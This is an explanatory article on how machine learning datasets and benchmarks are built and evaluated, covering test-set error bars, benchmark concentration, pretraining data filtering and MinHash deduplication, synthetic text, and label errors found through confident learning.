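# How machine learning datasets and benchmarks are curated, documented and shared, and what the FAIR norms try to fix

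## What are datasets and benchmarks, and why does machine learning depend on them?

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The resulting program is called a model. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical scans, with or without the right answers attached. Developers train models on some datasets and test them on others. A benchmark is a fixed test, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models.

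A modern model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Developers find out by running it on examples and counting the mistakes. A model trained on a bad dataset can learn the dataset's faults, and a test with the same faults can fail to reveal them.

### From photographs to a leaderboard

Suppose a small team wants a program that names the bird in a garden photograph, choosing among ten species. The team gathers 10,000 photographs, some from its own cameras and some from the web. Choices at this stage already limit the result: if nearly all the robins sit on snow, the model may come to treat snow as the sign of a robin. People then look at each photograph and record a species. The recorded answer is the label, and for scoring it counts as the truth even where the person who entered it took a dunnock for a sparrow. (Label errors of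 this sort turn up in famous test sets too.)

Next the team splits the collection into three sets. About 8,000 photographs form the training set. The training procedure repeatedly runs the model on these, compares each guess with the label and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. Another 1,000 form the validation set, which the team uses to compare versions of the model that differ in size or length of training. The last 1,000 form the test set, which the team doesn't look at until it has made all its choices.

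The team holds photographs back because a model can memorise its training examples, scoring almost perfectly on them and badly on anything new. Validation scores can also mislead, though less severely. A team that picks the best of twenty versions has partly picked the luckiest one, so that version's validation score tends to be too high.

On the test set, the chosen model gets 800 photographs right, an accuracy of 80%. If the team publishes its data and invites others to do better, it has made a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Researchers tested new methods on MNIST for some years, but current methods reach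 about 99.87% accuracy and researchers regard it as solved.

Competitions also hide the test set from entrants, who receive the training set, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes. Teams can submit models repeatedly, and the leaderboard ranks each team by its best score so far. The ranking therefore again favors versions that got lucky, this time on the test set, which was meant to avoid that problem.

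### Why a score is an estimate

The bird team has no special interest in its 1,000 test photographs. It wants to know how often the model will be right on photographs that nobody has taken yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka accordingly separate two quantities. The empirical error is the average over the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ a photograph, yᵢ its label, n the number of photographs and ℓ the rule that charges, say, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is the same average over everything the source of the photographs could ever produce. The first is a sound estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the model, if the items are independent draws from one unchanging source, and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions can suffice, though the margin of error may then be wider.

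How wide is the margin in the good case? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. When every answer is simply right or wrong, an accuracy p on n items has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

For the bird model, 0.8 × 0.2 divided by 1,000 is 0.00016. The square root of that gives a standard error of about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the model's accuracy, from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs, so halving it takes four times as many. With only 100 photographs, it would be 4 percentage points.

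These margins matter most when two models have similar scores. If a rival scores 82% on the same test set, the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as independent, is about 1.75 points, and the interval around the 2-point lead runs from about −1.4 to +5.4. Comparing the models photograph by photograph narrows the interval, because both tend to get the same hard cases wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval still includes zero, yet the leaderboard would rank the rival first.

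The photographs may also not be independent. If they come in bursts of the same bird on the same branch, 1,000 of them carry much less information than the formula assumes. Miller shows the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, so it misses errors from wrong labels and from poor construct validity, where a test fails to measure the ability it is named after.

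### How benchmarks became the measure of progress

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of this practice in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice became a norm through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA had funded projects that promised a lot, such as a 1966 plan to have students build much of a visual system in one summer, and could not tell whether anything had improved. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which researchers worked on a concrete problem, built models with public data, and were scored on data they had not seen.

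Accounts differ on whether benchmarks helped cause the "AI winter", a slump in AI funding and interest, or were a response to it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on the winter because the best AI systems failed to beat simple statistics. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) says funders introduced benchmarks after the winter to see what their grants had produced.

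Around the same time, a graduate student named David Aha created the UCI repository, where researchers could download shared datasets, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The best-known benchmark, ImageNet, came later. It is a large collection of labelled photographs and was the basis of a competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

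Koch and colleagues point out that a rich institution can pay to collect and label the data for a shared benchmark, which lets poorer ones take part. A single agreed metric also lets strangers settle quickly whether a method is better, without waiting for peer review or a theory of why it works. Other sciences have adopted shared benchmarks too. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, began in 1994, and John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that had far outperformed earlier methods on it.

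Statisticians advise keeping test sets private, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the researchers behind each paper could have tuned their model to the same test images. By the textbook rules of statistics, this should have made the model rankings less reliable, but they largely agree with those on ImageNet, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers also built a dataset, ImageNot, to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the ranking stayed the same, though the accuracies changed. For the bird team, this means that "model A beats model B" may well hold on another collection of photographs,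 but the 80% accuracy probably will not. Hardt does not extend this conclusion to language models, whose makers train them on huge crawls of the web that may include material close to the test.

### A few datasets, used again and again

A shared test is convenient, which gives researchers a reason to keep using it. Koch and colleagues measured the extent to which they were doing so by 2020. They downloaded data in June 2021 from Papers With Code, a partly volunteer-built catalogue of papers, datasets and results. Their main analysis covered 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers across 133 tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis.

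For each task, the study computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average gap in usage between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average usage. A value of 0 means that papers use every dataset equally often, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank figures the study cites. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the study estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, where the estimate depended on the choice of statistical model.

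Many of the popular datasets were created for a different task from the one they were used for. In more than half of the tasks, these borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use; the corresponding figure was 71.9% for computer vision and 27.4% for language. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested on data made for that purpose. Most tasks had more datasets created for them than borrowed from other tasks, but researchers used the new ones less. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all use.

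Some concentration is healthy, as the paper acknowledges, because a test means little until many people have tried it, and only a few organisations can obtain hospital records or driving logs. The catalogue also doesn't separate datasets that researchers re-annotated for a new task from those they reused unchanged, and only the second practice is an obvious worry. The figures predate the changes that chatbots brought to the field.

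Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, conclude more broadly that the pursuit of benchmark scores narrowed research as a whole. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they argue that several rival approaches, including support vector machines, faded quickly around 2014, partly because the usual tests suited methods that improve with scale. This effect is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that deep networks had become more accurate than the older methods, and that accuracy was valuable in itself.

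### Why data work earns less credit

If researchers get papers published by improving scores on known datasets, they have little reason to spend time making better datasets. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied the practical effects of this incentive in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Between May and July 2020, the Google Research team interviewed 53 people, for about 75 minutes each, who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 were in or worked mainly on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West Africa.

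"'Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work ..." coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and grows as the project goes on. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common trigger, at 54.7%, was the messiness of the physical world. For example, models for eye disease trained on spotless images failed when specks of dust got on the pictures. Such faults could take two or three years to surface. The next most common trigger was a lack of expertise in the field of application (43.4%). In one wildlife project, patrollers disputed the poaching sites that a model predicted, and the developers learned that their data left out most of the attacks. Conflicting rewards (32.1%) arose where nurses or rangers had to collect data on top of their ordinary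 work, often for no extra pay. Poor documentation between organisations followed at 20.8%.

Interviewees said that papers on models brought citations and jobs, while nobody tracked improvements to data. They also said that clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. University courses used small, clean datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect their own data from scratch.

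The study shows how such failures unfold, and that experienced people in quite different countries describe them in similar terms. Its 92% figure is not a failure rate for machine learning, because the authors recruited partly through their own contacts and deliberately chose demanding fields. They also relied on participants' accounts because the pandemic prevented them from observing the work.

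Later interviews suggest that the imbalance has lasted. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 dataset makers between November 2023 and March 2024. "Fair" in the title means fair to different groups of people and is unrelated to the FAIR principles. Although NeurIPS, a leading conference, had run a track for dataset papers since 2021, one participant still called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and others found few places to publish and little money for upkeep. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (2024), on audio research, adds that reviewers typically look for performance, efficiency and novelty, so papers that question the foundations have a harder time in review.

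The newest of these studies, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), finds that the work itself is getting harder. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them in the car industry, between April and June 2026. One engineer's team had too many labels to check by hand, so it ran a trained model over the data and treated unusually large errors as a sign of a wrong label. This catches many wrong labels, but it misses mistakes that were also common in the labels the model learned from. Other practitioners described teams that each looked after one source or one check, with nobody responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that all looked correct. These studies use small samples of people with a stake in data, and they cannot show how large the gap in credit is.

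### Curation, documentation and metadata

The word "curation" causes some confusion because archivists and machine learning researchers use it differently. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) explains that for archivists and librarians, data curation means managing data through its whole life, from planning through appraisal, storage and preservation to later reuse. In machine learning the word often means only gathering the data or, in model training, selecting and cleaning it. The bird team curates in this narrower sense when it throws out blurred photographs, but in the archivists' sense it must also make sure that the files still open in ten years and that someone answers when a user reports a wrong label.

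Documentation is a description of the dataset written for people. An example is that the team took most of its photographs in three gardens in early spring, so young birds are rare. Metadata is structured information that software can read, such as the licence, the creators, the file format and the name of each field. A search engine can filter datasets by licence, but a person has to recognise that taking most of the photographs in early spring is a problem.

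In conversation, people often say "metadata" for both. Sambasivan and colleagues report that a robotics team lost four months of medical data because it lacked metadata, after collaborators changed the structure of the records without understanding the context. They also describe two aquaculture practitioners who had a rare chance to collect data in Nordic waters and took field notes so detailed that they recorded the time of a lunch break. When a fault later appeared in the data, the practitioners were able to save a large part of the dataset because of that note.

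## How much does the selection and cleaning of training data change a model?

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, mostly web pages. Developers call this stage pretraining. Large collections contain trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read, so programs decide which pages to keep. Small models with the same design, training method and number of training tokens have differed by ten percentage points on average across eleven benchmarks, solely because they were trained on different published datasets.

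### From a crawl to plain text

Most open datasets start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Later processing steps cannot recover pages that its crawler never reached. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 200 billion documents, or about 240 trillion tokens, from everything the archive had gathered before 2023.

The HTML of a web page mixes the article with menus, advertisements and layout code. A program called an extractor is designed to keep only the main text. Models trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text scored 20.7 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers. Models trained on text from two stricter extractors, resiliparse and trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5.

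Text extractors that seem almost equivalent can produce quite different datasets. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same web crawl and applied the same filters to each output. Of all the pages that survived filtering, 61% did so with only one extractor. Combining the three, with slightly looser filters, yielded up to 71% more tokens than using the extractor resiliparse alone (58% after another round of duplicate removal), while scores on standard tests held steady. The choice of extractor mattered most for tables. The extractor jusText usually deletes them, and a model trained partly on its version of table-rich pages scored 1.6% on questions about tables, compared with 11.9% for resiliparse.

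### What the filters throw away

Rules and classifiers then discard most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several common filters to one sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only pages that a classifier rated as English left 28.2% of the tokens. A rule against repeated lines and phrases left 45.3%, though it can also remove song lyrics. Requiring at least two common words such as "the" or "with" left 50.4%, but can exclude price lists and program code. A fuller set of rules, modelled on the earlier RefinedWeb dataset, left 13%. Also removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier produced DCLM-Baseline, the DataComp-LM project's dataset, with 2.1% of the original tokens.

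The quality classifier scores each web page by how closely it resembles text the developers chose as good. For DCLM-Baseline, they chose a set of instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They used ordinary web pages as the contrast and kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. A model trained this way scored 41.0 on CORE, while one of the same size scored 35.7 when the developers used Wikipedia as the good examples instead. Human ratings of quality were of little help in picking useful text.

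Blocklists are a crude way to filter data. C4, an older and widely used web dataset, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of sexual and offensive terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the excluded documents were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or same-sex relationships.

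Newer filters, which learn from examples, seem to have a similar bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. By their count, the dialect made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages. These counts are uncertain. The classifier that identified the dialect was trained on tweets, and when native speakers checked C4 texts that it had labelled as the dialect with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 2021 figures depend on the same classifier.

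Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, avoided the problem by looking at explicit mentions of identity. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, though their sample deliberately included many on which the automated systems disagreed.

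There is less evidence on how these losses affect the finished model. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, reports that a model trained on the Dolma dataset was worse at predicting slang terms that Dolma's quality filter scored low. It found no such link for toxicity scores. Odd spelling could explain both the low quality scores and the poor predictions, so this is weak evidence that the filter made the model worse.

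### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Web archives contain the same text many times over, and a model trained on a passage too often may memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find because they share the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from each document's text. A program keeps one document per hash and drops the rest. The collection for the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) still contained 12.7 billion documents after this step.

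Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the examples of licences that differ only in the names filled in and filler text that websites repeat to attract search engines. Checking every pair among 12.7 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons, but MinHash avoids nearly all of them.

The method first turns each document into a set of short overlapping word sequences, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

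J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two documents contain 100 different sequences between them and share 80, then J = 0.8. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Each of the 100 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that sequence is one of the 80 they share, which happens with probability J. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) uses this result to build the full method. Repeating the process with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers.

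The program then cuts the signature into b bands of r numbers each, and flags two documents if they agree on every number in at least one band. It sorts documents into buckets by band, so it only has to compare those that share a bucket. The chance of a flag follows in three steps:

- The documents agree on all r numbers of a given band with probability J^r.
- They fail to match in any of the b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b.
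- MinHash therefore flags them with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With b = 20 bands of r = 5 numbers each, a single band matches with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 at J = 0.8. All twenty fail to match with probability 0.672²⁰ ≈ 0.0004, so the method flags about 99.96% of such pairs. At J = 0.5, a band matches with probability about 0.031, and the method flags about 47% of pairs; at J = 0.3, it flags about 5%. More numbers per band make the method stricter. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, uses 14 bands of 8, which by the same formula flags about 92% of pairs at J = 0.8 and 5% at J = 0.5.

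Olmo 3's developers also computed the actual similarity of each pair of documents flagged as near-copies, to rule out false matches. This stage removed about a quarter of the documents and left 9.8 billion. They ran it separately on 32 parts of the collection, so it did not compare near-copies in different parts.

Removing more copies does not always help. The developers of FineWeb, another dataset built from Common Crawl, went from the newest crawl to the oldest and dropped any page that resembled one they had already kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that, for one old crawl, a model trained on the text they kept performed worse than one trained on the text they removed. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online and turn up in later crawls, while junk is often unique. Removing duplicates within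 each crawl separately worked better. For FineWeb2, the developers recorded how many copies each page had and used the count to decide which pages to repeat in training.

### Mixing sources

Developers often add books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and program code to web text. In DataComp-LM, taking 33% of the training mix from such sources raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the rest was C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest was DCLM-Baseline. The loss may be due to chance. Li, Gardner and colleagues repeated training runs at the same small scale and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points on a similar average, so two single runs can easily differ by a point. The safer conclusion is that extra sources help poorly filtered web text more than well-filtered web text.

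Code and mathematics are a special case, because general web text contains little of either. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe in which each makes up at least 15% of the training mix. When used to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 300 billion tokens, the recipe beat the developers' previous one on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and mathematics. The two recipes differ in several ways, so the gains cannot be attributed to the mix alone.

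### Experiments that change only the data

When two published models differ in score, the cause could be the data, the design, the amount of computing or the training settings. Ordinary benchmarks fix the data and let researchers change the model, but DataComp, a benchmark for models that handle images and text, fixes the model and training recipe and lets entrants change the data. DataComp-LM does the same for language models. Entrants choose one of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. They select text from a supplied pool or add their own, train with the supplied code, and test the trained model on 53 tasks.

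The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. At the largest scale, changing only the details of the quality filter moved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 35% to 44%. Guessing gives 25%. In a longer run, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with added code and mathematics reached 64%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computing, but that comparison is not controlled because the two models differ in more than their data.

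*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent comparison of finished datasets. The researchers trained the same model design at four sizes on nine datasets and published every intermediate version. The table gives scores for the largest models, which have 1.7 billion parameters. The last column leaves out MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests that appear to favor models trained on text already written as instructions or questions.

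| Dataset | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests (%) | Average without the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 67 | 69 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1 trillion | 64 | 68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 60 | 67 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 57 | 64 |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 56 | 59 |
| Comma-0.1 | 300 billion | 50 | 56 |
| CommonCorpus-en | 300 billion | 47 | 53 |

The ten-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and CommonCorpus-en at 300 billion tokens persists after the change of tests, but Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over FineWeb-Edu at a trillion tokens shrinks from seven points to two. Much of the apparent advantage in data quality at the top of the table comes from text in a format that suits two of the tests.

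The study also complicates a finding from DataComp-LM, where the scores of ten curation methods on small models correlated strongly with their scores on larger ones (0.84 for the smallest scale). This suggested that small trials were a good guide to large runs. Most of the nine datasets in this study also kept their order. But MixtureVitae, which contains an unusual amount of mathematics, code and synthetic text, ranked eighth on the smallest model and fourth on the largest, so a team that ran only the small trial would have rejected it.

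### Does better data beat more data?

As a rough comparison of quantity and quality, training on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 300 billion raised the average score by three points. Switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ at a trillion tokens added another seven points, but only two when the two format-sensitive tests are excluded. On the remaining nine tests, then, more data helped slightly more than better data.

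Filtering helps most when computing is scarce. A developer who can train on only a small part of the web should choose the best part, and in DataComp-LM keeping the top 10% of pages beat keeping 15% or 20%. With more computing, a strict filter leaves too little text, so the model has to be trained on the same text repeatedly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of more than 500 models, estimates that the best share to keep is about 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and about 30% for one of 10²³.

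Mohri and colleagues tested an extreme case of this. They drew 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made the five filtered versions described above, and trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped. They measured the error in predicting three other collections of text, all much cleaner than the raw crawl. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they were trained long enough. Larger models even benefited from added pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because words that belong together still appeared on the same page.

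The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which long runs repeated hundreds of times, so it is no surprise that it did worse than no filtering. But the English filter, which left more than a quarter of the text, also did worse. For the whole of Common Crawl, the researchers estimate that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That estimate extrapolates from results on at most 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion. It also leaves out synthetic text, which could raise the amount of compute needed. Filtering still makes sense for now, but the right amount depends on how much compute is available, and a threshold tuned on small models will probably be too strict for a large one.

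### When the benchmark chooses the data

Developers usually choose a filter by training models on its output and comparing their benchmark scores. Over many rounds, the data comes to suit the benchmarks. The 2025 study of 500 models openly selected data to suit benchmarks, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR ranks web pages by their similarity to questions from the training parts of ten benchmarks and keeps the top tenth. The researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so the gains do not come from contamination, in which a model has already seen the test.

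On those ten benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5 with BETR and 64.8 with the DCLM-Baseline filter. On 39 other benchmarks, BETR did worse, averaging 44.2 against 46.3. Targeting a single test hurt performance on other tests more. A model trained on pages that resembled HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while one trained on pages that resembled MMLU scored 53.0%. When BETR targeted the 39 varied benchmarks instead, the model averaged 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten, which suggests that a broad target lowers scores on other benchmarks much less.

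*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the word "quality". Classifier filters raised benchmark scores without necessarily making the model better at predicting the high-quality text the filters used as examples. Training on the pages they selected could even beat training on those examples. A better score therefore does not show that the filter found more text like its examples.

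### Synthetic text

If strict filters leave too little text, developers can have a language model write more, and this is already common. The open dataset Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. These were made by rephrasing web pages, with the best pages rephrased in five styles. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, around 40% of them synthetic. In the Solar Open 2 recipe, 60% of the text is synthetic.

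A fair test of synthetic text compares it with repeating the real text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) does this with equal computing. In its larger setting, one model trains on 50 billion real tokens repeated about twenty times, for a trillion in total, while the other trains on a mix of those tokens and text generated from them. Adding synthetic text improved results by between 0.14% and 3.74%, depending on the benchmark.

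These are modest gains. The stronger results for Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae are harder to interpret, because those datasets also differ in how they were filtered and mixed. Rephrasing also makes contamination harder to detect, since a search for matching phrases will not find a reworded test question.

### What published recipes leave out

Anyone who wants to check such results has to rebuild the training data, which is impossible for many well-known models. Li, Fang and colleagues note that Meta, Mistral and Google released the weights (the trained numbers) of Llama, Mistral and Gemma but kept the training sets private and described them only in broad terms.

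A fuller description can still leave out details needed to rebuild the dataset. "We filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl" doesn't identify the crawls. Besides the list of crawls, a rebuilder needs the extractor, because most surviving pages depended on it, as well as the filter thresholds and the examples behind the quality classifier. For deduplication, they need both the MinHash settings and the order of processing, which determines which copy stays. If the dataset includes synthetic text, the recipe also has to name the model that wrote it and include the instructions the model received. Mixing ratios like those for Solar Open 2 describe the final dataset but aren't enough to recreate it.

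A small error in how a paper describes its cleaning can also change which data a reader keeps. The RefinedWeb paper describes its MinHash settings as "20 buckets of 450 hashes". Those settings would flag only about 20% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.99 and practically none at 0.8. With the two numbers swapped, the method would flag over 99% of pairs at 0.8. The swapped version fits the paper's stated aim of catching pages that differ in a few details, so the numbers are probably reversed in the text. A reader who used the settings as printed would keep far more near-copies.

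Outsiders also cannot test how the order of training data affected a model if its developers released only the finished weights. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on a small model with a fully open recipe, tested whether placing more high-quality text near the end of pretraining still made a difference after later training. This required two separate pretraining runs on the same text in different orders.

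## How often are the labels and answer keys in test sets wrong?

Developers who choose training data or models by benchmark score rely on the test's answers being correct. Auditors have estimated that the share of faulty items in widely used tests ranges from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 42% in a test of very hard mathematics. These rates are hard to compare because auditors count different things as faults and often check only part of a test. Wrong answers usually lower all scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking nearly unchanged. They matter more when two models have close scores or when one has learned the wrong answers.

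### How wrong answers get into a test

Many labels come from crowd workers, who are usually paid by the item and so earn less if they stop to look something up. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had crowd workers and experts review the same suspicious ImageNet labels. The workers spent 5 seconds on each image and the experts 67. Both groups rejected about 42% of the labels, so haste did little harm at that step. But the workers accepted a suggested replacement for 24.7% of the images and the experts for only 17.7%, because the experts more often saw that neither label fitted.

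Other errors come from copying. Students compiled the multiple-choice exam MMLU from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues describe questions whose answer is B in the source but C in MMLU, and others that lack the context needed to answer them. They found errors of some kind in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

Some questions have no single right answer. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, though many photographs show several things, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that a model can be marked wrong for naming something that is in the photograph but isn't its label. ImageNet also has classes that are impossible to tell apart, such as its two for the maillot, a kind of swimsuit.

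Automatic labelling introduces its own errors. In QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches from an online game, each label is the word the player was trying to draw, even if the sketch looks like something else. Scoring can also go wrong when the answer key is correct. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key says "4". This problem is harder to avoid in programming tests, which score code by running it, because the checks may fail a working solution that differs from the one their writer had in mind.

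### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so confident learning uses a model's predictions to choose which labels people should check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it into a general method in *Confident Learning*.

1. The auditor splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and has it predict the fourth. After four rounds, every photograph has predictions from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on the photograph might simply have memorised its wrong label.
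2. For each class, the auditor computes a threshold: the average probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that label. Suppose it is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. A model that is habitually sure about dogs thus has to be surer before its opinion counts.
3. The auditor builds a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each likely true class. A photograph labelled "fox" with a probability of 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for fox goes under "dog". One with 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox reaches neither threshold, so it goes nowhere. If a photograph reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins.
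4. The auditor scales each row to match the number of examples with that label. Say 1,000 photographs have the label "fox", and the table has 720 of them under "fox", 80 under "dog" and 200 nowhere. Scaling gives 900 and 100, so an estimated 10% of the fox labels are wrong. Adding up such cells over all classes gives ρ, the estimated share of wrong labels in the dataset.
5. For each example, the auditor takes the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other. The photograph in step 3 gets 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. In a dataset of n examples, the ρn with the lowest values go to human reviewers.

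Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the chance of an error depends only on the true class and the model's probabilities stay within certain limits of the ideal ones. Real data breaks the first condition when, for example, a blurred photo of a dog is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. In practice, the method therefore produces a list of labels that may be wrong.

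### The audit of ten test sets

In the 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues used the method to flag suspect labels in ten well-known datasets, then showed the flagged examples to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five workers judged each example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged examples. On average across the datasets, the workers rejected 51% of the suspect labels, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

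| Dataset | Contents | Suspect labels | Suspects judged wrong (%) | Wrong labels in the whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny pictures, 10 classes | 275 | 20 | 0.54 |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90 | 1.35 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 6.8 million | 75 | 10.12 |

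Some of these apparent errors are disagreements among the workers. For IMDB, where the label says whether a film review is positive or negative, the workers rejected 725 labels. Most workers chose the opposite label in only 173 of those cases, and no answer won a majority in the other 552. Clear errors therefore make up about 0.7% of the IMDB test set, out of the 2.9% that workers rejected. For ImageNet, a majority agreed on a specific replacement for about half of the rejected labels.

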